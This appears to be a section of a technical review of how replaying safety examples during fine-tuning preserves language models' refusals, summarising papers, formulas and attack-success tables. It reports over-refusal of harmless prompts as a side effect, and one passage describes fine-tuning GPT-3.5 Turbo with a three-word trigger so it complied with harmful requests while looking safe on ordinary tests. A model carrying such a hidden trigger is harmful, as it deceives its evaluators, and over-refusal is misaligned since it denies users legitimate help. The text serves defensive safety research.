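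For a target with mass α on the old mode, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the reverse divergence is lowest when the model's mass on that mode, β, equals α, so the model keeps the old mode. An old mode that is already correct also drifts little, because the pull on it shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. At δ = 6, this factor is about 0.01.

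The comparison with supervised training is uneven, however, because the target for reinforcement learning already includes the old behaviour, while supervised training uses only new data. Given the same mixed target, supervised training would also keep the old mass. The paper's worked example uses a reward whose optimum is the desired mixture, but a different reward can still destroy the old mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show this for TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model while searching for a solution to one hard problem. If the new mode has a higher reward and there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, β falls to zero. When the modes overlap, a penalty helps only above a certain strength.

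Replay has a different role in reinforcement learning. If β is small, a batch of the model's own outputs may contain nothing from the old mode, in which case that step effectively trains the model on the new task alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this starvation. To prevent it, they draw a share f of each batch from the old data and reweight every example by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixed batch. The weights never exceed 1/(1 − f). The average gradient stays the same, so replay doesn't change the objective.

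The chance that a batch of N examples contains no old examples is at most (1 − f)^N. At f = 0.03, this upper bound is 61% for batches of 16 and 2% for batches of 128. The same calculation applies to supervised data mixing if the software draws examples at random. Gaps between safety examples do little harm in supervised mixing if each update is small, and a developer can avoid long gaps by placing one safety example in every second batch of 16.

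The reweighting also limits how much replay can help a model that has already lost the old behaviour. If β has fallen to 0.1% and the modes don't overlap, each replayed example at f = 0.03 has a weight of only about 0.03. Replay makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't strengthen its average pull towards the old mode. Supervised replay doesn't reduce the weight of examples in this way, and a refusal to which the model now assigns low probability produces a large loss.

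### Training on the model's own answers

Experiments with language models also show less forgetting in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, but they suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others, including two safety test sets. The supervised runs used correct answers from a larger model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

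| Training task | Gain, supervised | Drop on other tasks, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop on other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also forgot little, although they learned less. Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes as training proceeds. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced it to little or none. Forgetting is measured here as an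 average drop over several tasks, so these results don't show how much refusal survived.

The two-mode model comes from the same paper. In simulation, a learner with both modes lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old mode under supervised training, while the reverse divergence left that mode largely intact. A learner with only one mode forgot slightly less under supervised training than under the reverse divergence. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new target was far from anything the learner already produced.

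Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a more specific explanation. Many different models can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution nearest the original model in KL divergence. In their experiments, a quadratic function of the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task's prompts, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

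Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test whether on-policy training is necessary. The network had to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the answers are close to what the model would already produce.

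Divergence from the original model can't fully explain forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge, training on the larger model's answers caused more divergence than training on its own, but less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on scientific questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits but learned the task more slowly.

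Another possible cause is that supervised training teaches the wording preferred in the new data as well as the correct answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several ways. Learning the preferred wording can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, even if every example is correct. A reward that treats all correct wordings alike avoids that shift in the idealised model.

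Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had a model answer old prompts after each task, kept its best answers and replayed them with ordinary supervised training. They tested this on eight tasks in sequence, with a replay set equal to 1% of the new data. Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks without replay, 4.3 with replay of the datasets' reference answers, and 2.3 with replay of its own answers.

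Replaying a model's own answers does almost nothing except counteract drift from the earlier model. If the answers are unfiltered, the average gradient is exactly zero at the start and points back towards the earlier model as the model moves away. Reference answers can pull the model in a new direction from the first step. Answer quality still matters, since replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying reference answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far each update moves the model, but it covers only the replayed part of the batch, so the new task's gradient can still push the model further.

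In reinforcement learning, stored answers can become outdated as the model changes. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ten reasoning tasks in sequence. Final average accuracy was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with stored answers from an earlier version of the model, and 63.3% when the current model wrote new answers to the old prompts. Across all five task sequences, replay with new answers improved final accuracy by 6.4 points on average but slightly increased forgetting. The gain came from learning the new tasks better, which is plausible for reasoning tasks that share skills but much less so for refusal and school mathematics.

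## Experiments on how many safety examples are needed

The kernel bounds allow for anything from about 20 well-chosen safety examples to a few thousand. Experiments on language models suggest that a few dozen to a few hundred are often enough to prevent most of the damage from a downstream task. Adding more soon stops helping. Large numbers of safety examples can make the model refuse harmless requests, and in a few tests they also raised the attack success rate.

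### The first mixing tests

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and then gave them 330 harmful ones from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers rated 5. One pass over Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 general instructions with answers, raised the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised the ASR slightly less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases.

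They then mixed safety examples into three datasets for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the ASR, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Small dose | Medium dose | Large dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
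| 10 examples that teach obedience, 10 passes | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |

With Alpaca, the first 250 safety examples lowered the ASR by ten points, and adding another 750 had no measurable effect. The three results with safety examples differ by at most eight of the 330 test prompts, which could be due to chance. Even with 1,000 safety examples, the ASR was four times that of the original model.

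Qi and colleagues expected this gap because the original safety training used human preferences, while the added examples were only written refusals. Poor coverage is another possible reason. They found that harmless fine-tuning did the most damage in a few categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. If the replayed refusals seldom dealt with those subjects, adding more of the same kind would not help. Replaying equally similar prompts reaches a similar limit in a kernel model. The model also saw each refusal only once, and 250 refusals made up about 0.5% of the mixture.

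The safety examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chat model and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe answers, mostly refusals. In their own experiment, they added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the mixture for up to four passes.

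Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness, which a separate model scored from 0 to 4, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues judged 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) enough for a substantial improvement. General ability hardly changed, with accuracy on a reading test at 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts as if they were dangerous. Two other models, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, showed similar patterns.

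This experiment is the usual source for the advice to add a few per cent of safety data, and Alssum and colleagues cite it for their default of 5%. However, the LLaMA and Falcon models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment measured how many examples it takes to teach refusal and didn't test replay. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which ten refusals repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat, suggests that preserving refusal should take fewer examples.

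In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on six passes over GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and one pass over 2,483 safety examples. The safety examples made up 25% of the distinct examples, but only about 5% of the total once repeats are counted.

They repeated the test with three prompt templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's request. The first was minimal, the second added a general instruction to complete the task, and the third told the model to be safe. Each row of the table uses the same template for training and testing. DirectHarm4 is a set of 400 direct harmful requests. GSM-Danger has 100 prompts that begin like school mathematics problems and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving.

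| Template | DirectHarm4, no safety examples | DirectHarm4, with them | GSM-Danger, no safety examples | GSM-Danger, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11.0% | 0.3% | 22% | 14% |
| General instruction | 46.4% | 1.3% | 41% | 13% |
| Safety instruction | 15.8% | 2.5% | 38% | 12% |

The safety examples nearly eliminated compliance with blunt requests, which resemble the replayed prompts. On AdvBench, a second set of blunt requests, the attack success rate was zero with all three templates. Accuracy in mathematics did not fall. When the safety instruction was used, accuracy was 34.3% with the safety examples and 33.5% without them.

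Protection was much weaker on GSM-Danger, where the original model had complied with at most 4% of the prompts. A kernel model would predict this, because GSM-Danger prompts resemble the downstream task much more than they resemble the replayed prompts.

Changing the template protected the model better on these prompts. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with the minimal template and added the safety instruction only at test time, the ASR on GSM-Danger was 5% without any safety examples and 4% with them.

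### Five per cent replay on three tasks

Alssum and colleagues compared replay with several other methods under the same conditions. They first trained Llama-2-7B to be safe, using 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it for three passes over 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 coding tasks. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The methods that needed old data could use safety examples equal to 5% of the task data.

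Their main replay method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). With each stored prompt x, DER keeps z, the raw output scores that the safety-trained model gave before fine-tuning. Training then minimises

L_user(θ) + λ · E_{(x,z)∼memory} [ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ],

where f_θ(x) stands for the current model's scores and λ sets the strength of the second term. This is logit distillation, so a comparison with plain fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the stored scores and how much from seeing old prompts again.

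Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replays nothing. It adds a penalty on changes to the weights,

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ^safe)²,

where Fᵢ measures how sensitive the safety loss is to weight i. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activations on the user's prompts close to those of the safety-trained model. A-GEM uses stored examples only to correct any update that would raise the loss on them. Refresh Learning replays examples and adds a step that deliberately unlearns unimportant details. MagMax merges the weights of the models from before and after fine-tuning.

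| Method | Maths, ASR | Maths, score | Reviews, ASR | Reviews, score | Code, ASR | Code, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
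| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

All three methods that use stored safety examples brought the ASR below 2% on every task. EWC left it at 44.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics and more than halved the coding score. Its penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for small changes that are harmless individually but damage refusal together. A larger λ might have protected refusal better, but would probably have reduced task performance further.

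Replay slightly lowered task performance. Alssum and colleagues report a loss of less than 2 percentage points for DER and A-GEM, but their table shows losses in mathematics of 2.8 points for DER and 2.2 for A-GEM. With 500 test problems, differences of that size could be due to chance, but all three replay methods scored below plain fine-tuning in mathematics, so the loss is probably real.

DER also worked on other models fine-tuned on mathematics. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it lowered the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. Mistral's task score was 1.6 points lower, and Gemma's was 2.2 points higher.

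### Harmful examples in the user's data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers doesn't control what data the customers upload. To test this risk, Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the user's data with harmful requests and compliant answers from BeaverTails. The total stayed at 5,000 examples, so a 10% share means 500 harmful examples alongside 250 safety examples. The table gives the ASR after training on mathematics. Lisa is an existing defence that also uses safety data during fine-tuning.

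| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful | Maths score at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 21.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 20.6% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 19.6% |

With 30% harmful data, the harmful examples outnumbered the safety examples six to one, yet DER kept the ASR below 5%. A-GEM had done well on clean data, but its ASR rose to 16.6% with 10% harmful data. It can only remove the part of an update that conflicts with the stored examples, and harmful data constantly produce such conflicts.

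The LwF result at 10% harmful data may be unreliable. In the paper's main tables, LwF's ASRs on the three tasks are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% whether the data is clean or 10% harmful, and two of the three task scores are also identical. Separate training runs are unlikely to match this exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. If the true ASR at 10% is higher, the jump to 55.6% at 20% is less abrupt than it looks. LwF's apparent advantage over DER in over-refusal would also be in doubt, since that comparison uses the same ASR figures.

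Ordinary data mixing also did well. With 10% harmful data, it gave an ASR of 5.8% in mathematics, 6.4% on film reviews and 7.2% on code. This is better than one would expect from the formula for a flexible model that learns how often each kind of prompt comes with a refusal. If a test prompt is equally likely to come from the harmful examples and the safety examples, the formula predicts compliance at a rate of

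harmful examples / (harmful examples + safety examples).

| Experiment | Harmful examples | Safety examples | Predicted compliance | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 50% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, with mathematics | 500 | 250 | 67% | 5.8% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's in every row. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harm rating, which explains part of the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The formula also describes the end of training and ignores the starting point, and both models started out refusing most harmful requests. In the Llama-2 experiment, the harmful and safety examples came from different datasets, so the model could partly distinguish them.

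A malicious user can exploit that ability. Qi and colleagues added three nonsense words to each of 100 harmful requests and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these together with 100 ordinary safety examples. The ASR was 4.2% on plain test prompts but 63.3% when the prompts ended with the three words. The model followed the safety examples on prompts that looked like them and the harmful examples on prompts with the three words. A developer who tested only ordinary harmful prompts would have found the model almost as safe as before fine-tuning.

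Alssum and colleagues also varied the number of stored safety examples.

| Safety examples | DER, ASR | DER, maths score | Lisa, ASR | Lisa, maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 19.4% |
| 150 | 2.4% | 20.4% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| 250 | 2.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

The budget test seems to have used harmful data too, though this isn't in the table's caption. Its figures for 250 examples exactly match those of the 10%-harmful runs and differ from those of the clean runs. This makes the result more impressive. Even with 500 harmful examples in the data, 50 safety examples achieved about 98% of the reduction that 250 did. The remaining 1.2-point difference for DER could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.7 points if the tests used all of the roughly 1,250 prompts in the three safety sets.

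### Too many safety examples

Fang and colleagues tested larger amounts of safety data on OLMo2 and Llama-3-8B, using safety examples that the models had written themselves. They raised the mixing fraction from 0 to 0.3 while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A fraction of 0.1 worked best in most cases. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, it reduced OLMo2's ASR from 2.9% to 1.7% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and from 3.0% to 1.4% after fine-tuning on harder mathematics.

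The ASR then rose again at higher fractions. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, it was 0.9% at a fraction of 0.1 and 8.1% at 0.3. Fang and colleagues conjecture that a large amount of added data introduces noise that makes the model worse at identifying what is unsafe. Even at 0.3, the ASR was lower than the 10.5% measured before fine-tuning and the 22.9% measured after seven thousand steps without replay.

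At the default fraction of 0.1, most task scores changed by less than 1 point, but Mistral-7B lost 9.3 points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to and 4.2 points on medical questions.

Adding more examples from a poor safety dataset can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that even one random safety example per 100 task examples could raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR), depending on the safety dataset, and that larger shares of the dataset that raised it increased it further. Where extra safety data lowered the ASR, over-refusal generally rose.

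Over-refusal was also the main drawback of DER. With 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 8.9% of harmless prompts after fine-tuning on film reviews, 14.4% after mathematics and 16.1% after code. The rate after plain fine-tuning was about 1%, but a fairer baseline would be the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, which is not in the table. Alssum and colleagues describe DER's memory as containing harmful prompts with refusals, but none of the harmless prompts that made up half of the original safety training.

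Two studies of safety training suggest that over-refusal depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the number of refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese model whose refusal data was expanded to 1,539 examples without adding general instructions. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the earlier share removed most of the increase, even though the refusals stayed in the mixture. The model still refused some harmless requests, such as how to help a friend in a crisis, until the developers added more examples of helpful answers to such requests.

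*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one written in the style of a jailbreak, keeping the number of harmful prompts the same. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 74–84% to 30–51% for harmless prompts in that style, and from 32–36% to 14–17% for plain harmless prompts. Safety became somewhat worse, as the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the paired harmful prompts were the hardest available, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were selected at random.

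### A law for replayed pretraining text

No one has fitted a general formula for how safety depends on the amount of safety data mixed in, but one exists for pretraining text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text. They then did 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each, while replaying web text as 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the data. They measured forgetting as the rise in average loss on web text.

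For a model with N weights, D tokens of fine-tuning data and a replayed share p, they found

forgetting = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E,

where A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that depend on the kind of text. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times as large. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as a model about 6.4 times the size would. The formula predicted the loss on web text with an average error of about 0.5%.

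The table, calculated from the fitted constants, shows how much of the first term remains with replay.

| Fine-tuning text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| Program code from GitHub | 57% | 18% | 7% |
| Scientific papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. Their constants support this for mathematics, but for Wikipedia about half of the first term remains at 1% replay. Training on Wikipedia caused much less forgetting to begin with, because Wikipedia resembles ordinary web text. Without replay, the formula gives a first term of about 0.6 for mathematics and 0.1 for Wikipedia with the smallest model and 3 million tokens. The constant E, about 0.05 for every kind of text, remains even if the model trains only on web text. Bethune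 and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining.

The loss on the new text hardly depended on p, so replay barely interfered with learning it. These curves have the same shape as those for safety, with the largest gain coming from the first small amount of replay. But the formula describes an average loss over broad text, where a small rise means slightly worse predictions everywhere. A small rise in the safety loss could mean that the model reliably answers one particular kind of dangerous request.

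Bethune and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on scientific papers, keeping the replayed share at 1% and varying the amount of distinct web text it came from between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. More distinct text meant less forgetting. When there was little fine-tuning data, training was short and very little web text was enough. With more data, training lasted longer, and a small replay set was repeated so often that the model memorised it and forgot more of the rest. At a batch size of 32 and 1,800 steps, 1% replay uses about 600,000 tokens, so the model would train on a 32,000-token set about 18 times.

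### Count, share and number of passes

In nearly every test with suitable safety examples, a small number of them gave most of the protection that replay could provide. One reason, according to kernel theory, is that a few examples can protect whatever all harmful prompts have in common. Refusals are also easy to learn. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal. Within about 100 steps, the model gave that refusal almost word for word, even to harmful prompts it had never seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly.

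Repair after fine-tuning takes few examples too. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough to restore safety after 5,000. The task data grew 50-fold and the safety data fivefold, so neither a fixed number nor a fixed percentage of safety examples describes both cases. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety in five models by training on a single example for a few passes.

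A single example that works after several passes raises the question of what a dose is. Suppose a run makes e_s passes over n safety examples and e_t passes over M task examples. The safety share of all the examples the model sees is then

n·e_s / (n·e_s + M·e_t).

Researchers usually change one of these numbers and report the result as the effect of "more safety data", but several things change together.

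| What the researcher changes | Distinct safety examples | Share of examples seen | Passes over each safety example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds safety examples to a fixed task set | more | larger | same | longer training |
| Raises the share within a fixed total | more | larger | same | less task data |
| Repeats the same safety examples more often | same | larger | more | longer training |
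| Enlarges the memory but replays equally often | more | same | fewer | none |

Qi and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues used the first design, and Fang and colleagues used the second. Neither design can show whether the model benefits from seeing more varied refusals or just from seeing refusals more often. Lyu and colleagues used a large number of distinct safety examples (2,483), but these made up only 5% of the examples seen during training. If they had gone through the safety data six times, as they did with the task data, the same 2,483 examples would have made up 25%.

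The budget test for DER comes closest to the fourth design. Its safety term is an average over the memory multiplied by λ, so reducing the memory from 250 examples to 50 keeps the term's weight the same and makes each remaining example count five times as much. The small rise in ASR therefore suggests that 50 distinct examples cover most of what the test prompts have in common. But 50 may not be enough in ordinary mixing, where using fewer safety examples also reduces their total weight.

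The theory favours variety if training converges, but in a short run 50 refusals seen five times each may work about as well as 250 seen once. A test would have to vary the number of distinct examples and the number of passes separately, as Bethune and colleagues did for web text. Until someone does this for ordinary safety mixing, a rule such as "add 5%" is hard to apply to datasets of other sizes, because it would mean 25 safety examples for a task with 500 examples and 25,000 for a task with 500,000.

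## Experiments on which safety examples to replay

In their DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one safety example for every 100 task examples. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 4% to 59%, depending on how they chose the safety examples. Without safety data it was 20%, so a badly chosen replay set can be much worse than none.

### Refusals from every category of harm

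Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, took the 2,483 safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues and used a classifier to sort them into four types:

- a harmful request with a refusal;
- a harmful request with a safe answer that doesn't refuse;
- a harmless request with a refusal;
- a harmless request with a helpful answer.

Each fine-tuning run of Llama-2-7B used 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 randomly chosen examples of one type. Over ten random draws, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most. Helpfulness was about the same with every type.

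They then used a language model to label each example with the kinds of harm it involved, and compared several ways of choosing examples from the labelled set. One draws equally from every category. Another turns each example into a vector that represents its meaning and picks those closest to their category's average. Either rule can be restricted to refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the ASR on jailbreak prompts from SALAD-Bench, where the model without safety examples scored about 58%.

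| Safety examples | Random choice | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Replaying balanced refusals instead of randomly chosen examples lowered the ASR by at most about 7 points, while increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 250 lowered it by 36 points. By interpolation from the table, it would take about 200 random examples to match 150 balanced refusals. With 1,000 examples, the difference between the two selection methods is within the margin of error.

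Choosing the most typical refusals in each category gave less regular results. The ASR rose from 13.1% to 15.2% when the replay set grew from 250 examples to 350, but this may be chance because each size was run only once. In a kernel model, choosing typical examples would also leave the unusual prompts in each category poorly protected.

Larger replay sets increased over-refusal and improved safety by less and less. Doubling the balanced refusals from 500 to 1,000 lowered the attack success rate by only 1.5 points. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend a small, carefully chosen set.

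Their main model seems to have been the version of Llama-2 without safety training. If so, most of these results concern teaching refusal rather than preserving it. But the gain was similar in two chat models. With 100 examples, balanced refusals lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama-3-Instruct and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. That reduction is relative to using no safety data, and 100 examples added to 20,000 are 0.5%, not 0.05%.

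### Prompts that the model still answers unsafely

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They drew the safety examples from either BeaverTails or Aegis and used one for every 100 task examples. The table shows the ASR averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful prompts. "Balanced refusals" is the method of Pham and colleagues.

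| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, probably because many of its answers go along with the request. For example, one prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer begins to explain how to surprise an imaginary friend who loves eating bugs. Pham and colleagues had better results after they used GPT-4o mini to rewrite unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals. At every size they tried, this set gave a lower ASR than examples labelled safe in BeaverTails.

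DataRx is based on the idea that training on a refusal helps most if the model would otherwise have complied. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave each model harmful prompts from Aegis and separated those it refused from those it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed. All three models had a lower ASR after training on the prompts they had answered unsafely than after training on those they had refused.

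The full method replaces this division with a continuous score, computed before fine-tuning:

1. Take 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers. Record the model's internal activations at the end of each pair, and average them within each group. This gives a refusal centre Cᵣ and a compliance centre C_c for each of the model's L layers.
2. Score any request-answer pair d by how much closer its activations h(d) are to the refusal centre, using the cosine of the angle between vectors: R(d) = (1/L) · Σ_l [ cos(h_l(d), Cᵣ,l) − cos(h_l(d), C_c,l) ].
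3. Have the model answer each candidate prompt x. Rank the candidates by R(x, dataset's answer) − R(x, model's own answer), and keep the highest.

For a prompt about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24. The model already refused a prompt about robbing the Louvre, and the gap was −0.02, so DataRx ranked that example near the bottom.

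When Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by the dataset's answer alone and kept the top 100, Llama's ASR was 3.4% with Aegis and 6.7% with BeaverTails. Ranking by the gap between that answer and the model's own reduced these to 0.7% and 3.2%.

DataRx also selects only from refusals of harmful requests, and this filter may explain much of its advantage over random choice. For Llama with BeaverTails, balanced refusals gave 31 of the 46 points by which DataRx beat random examples. For Llama with Aegis, which has better answers, all the methods in the table scored within about 3 points of each other. Careful selection therefore helps most when the dataset is poor.

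Selecting the safety examples with the longest answers raised Llama's ASR to 53.7% even with Aegis, perhaps because long answers are less likely to be plain refusals.

Protection also varied with the task. With DataRx and Aegis, Llama's ASR was below 1.5% after the mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, but 15.0% after code and 10.6% after translation. This may be partly because long answers in the task data leave refusals a smaller share of the supervised tokens, but length can't fully explain the difference, since worked mathematics solutions are also fairly long.

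A low ASR doesn't by itself show that these examples preserve existing refusals. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with between 9.5% and 65.5% of the prompts in DirectHarm4, one of the test sets. Training on prompts that a model fails can correct those failures as well as prevent new ones. Testing only on prompts that the model refused before fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

In theory, replaying prompts that the model fails to refuse might also preserve more safety behaviour, because it trains the model towards refusal from the first step. Replaying refusals that the model already gives has little effect until fine-tuning has done some damage. If the two kinds of prompt share features, the early training on failed prompts could protect refusals on both.

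DataRx ranks its examples once, before training. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects examples throughout continued pretraining, in which a model trains on a large body of new text, based on how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the method scores a replay example by how much its loss has risen since training began, and a new example by how far its loss exceeds that of a second model already specialised in the new text. The batch consists of the highest-scoring half of all candidates, old and new. Replay therefore started at zero and grew to between 19% and 32% of the batch. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a fixed 10% replay share that learned the legal text equally well. On German text, the method replayed the most forgotten categories up to 2.1 times as often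 as their share of the pool would predict. It has to train the specialist first and score twice as many examples as it uses, although a smaller model can do this work for a larger one. Thede and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning rather than refusal. The delay could be a drawback for safety, because the method replays refusals only after the model has begun to forget them.

### Safety data that the model writes itself

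Fang and colleagues avoid public datasets by having the model write its own safety data. Their method, GR-SAP, has four steps:

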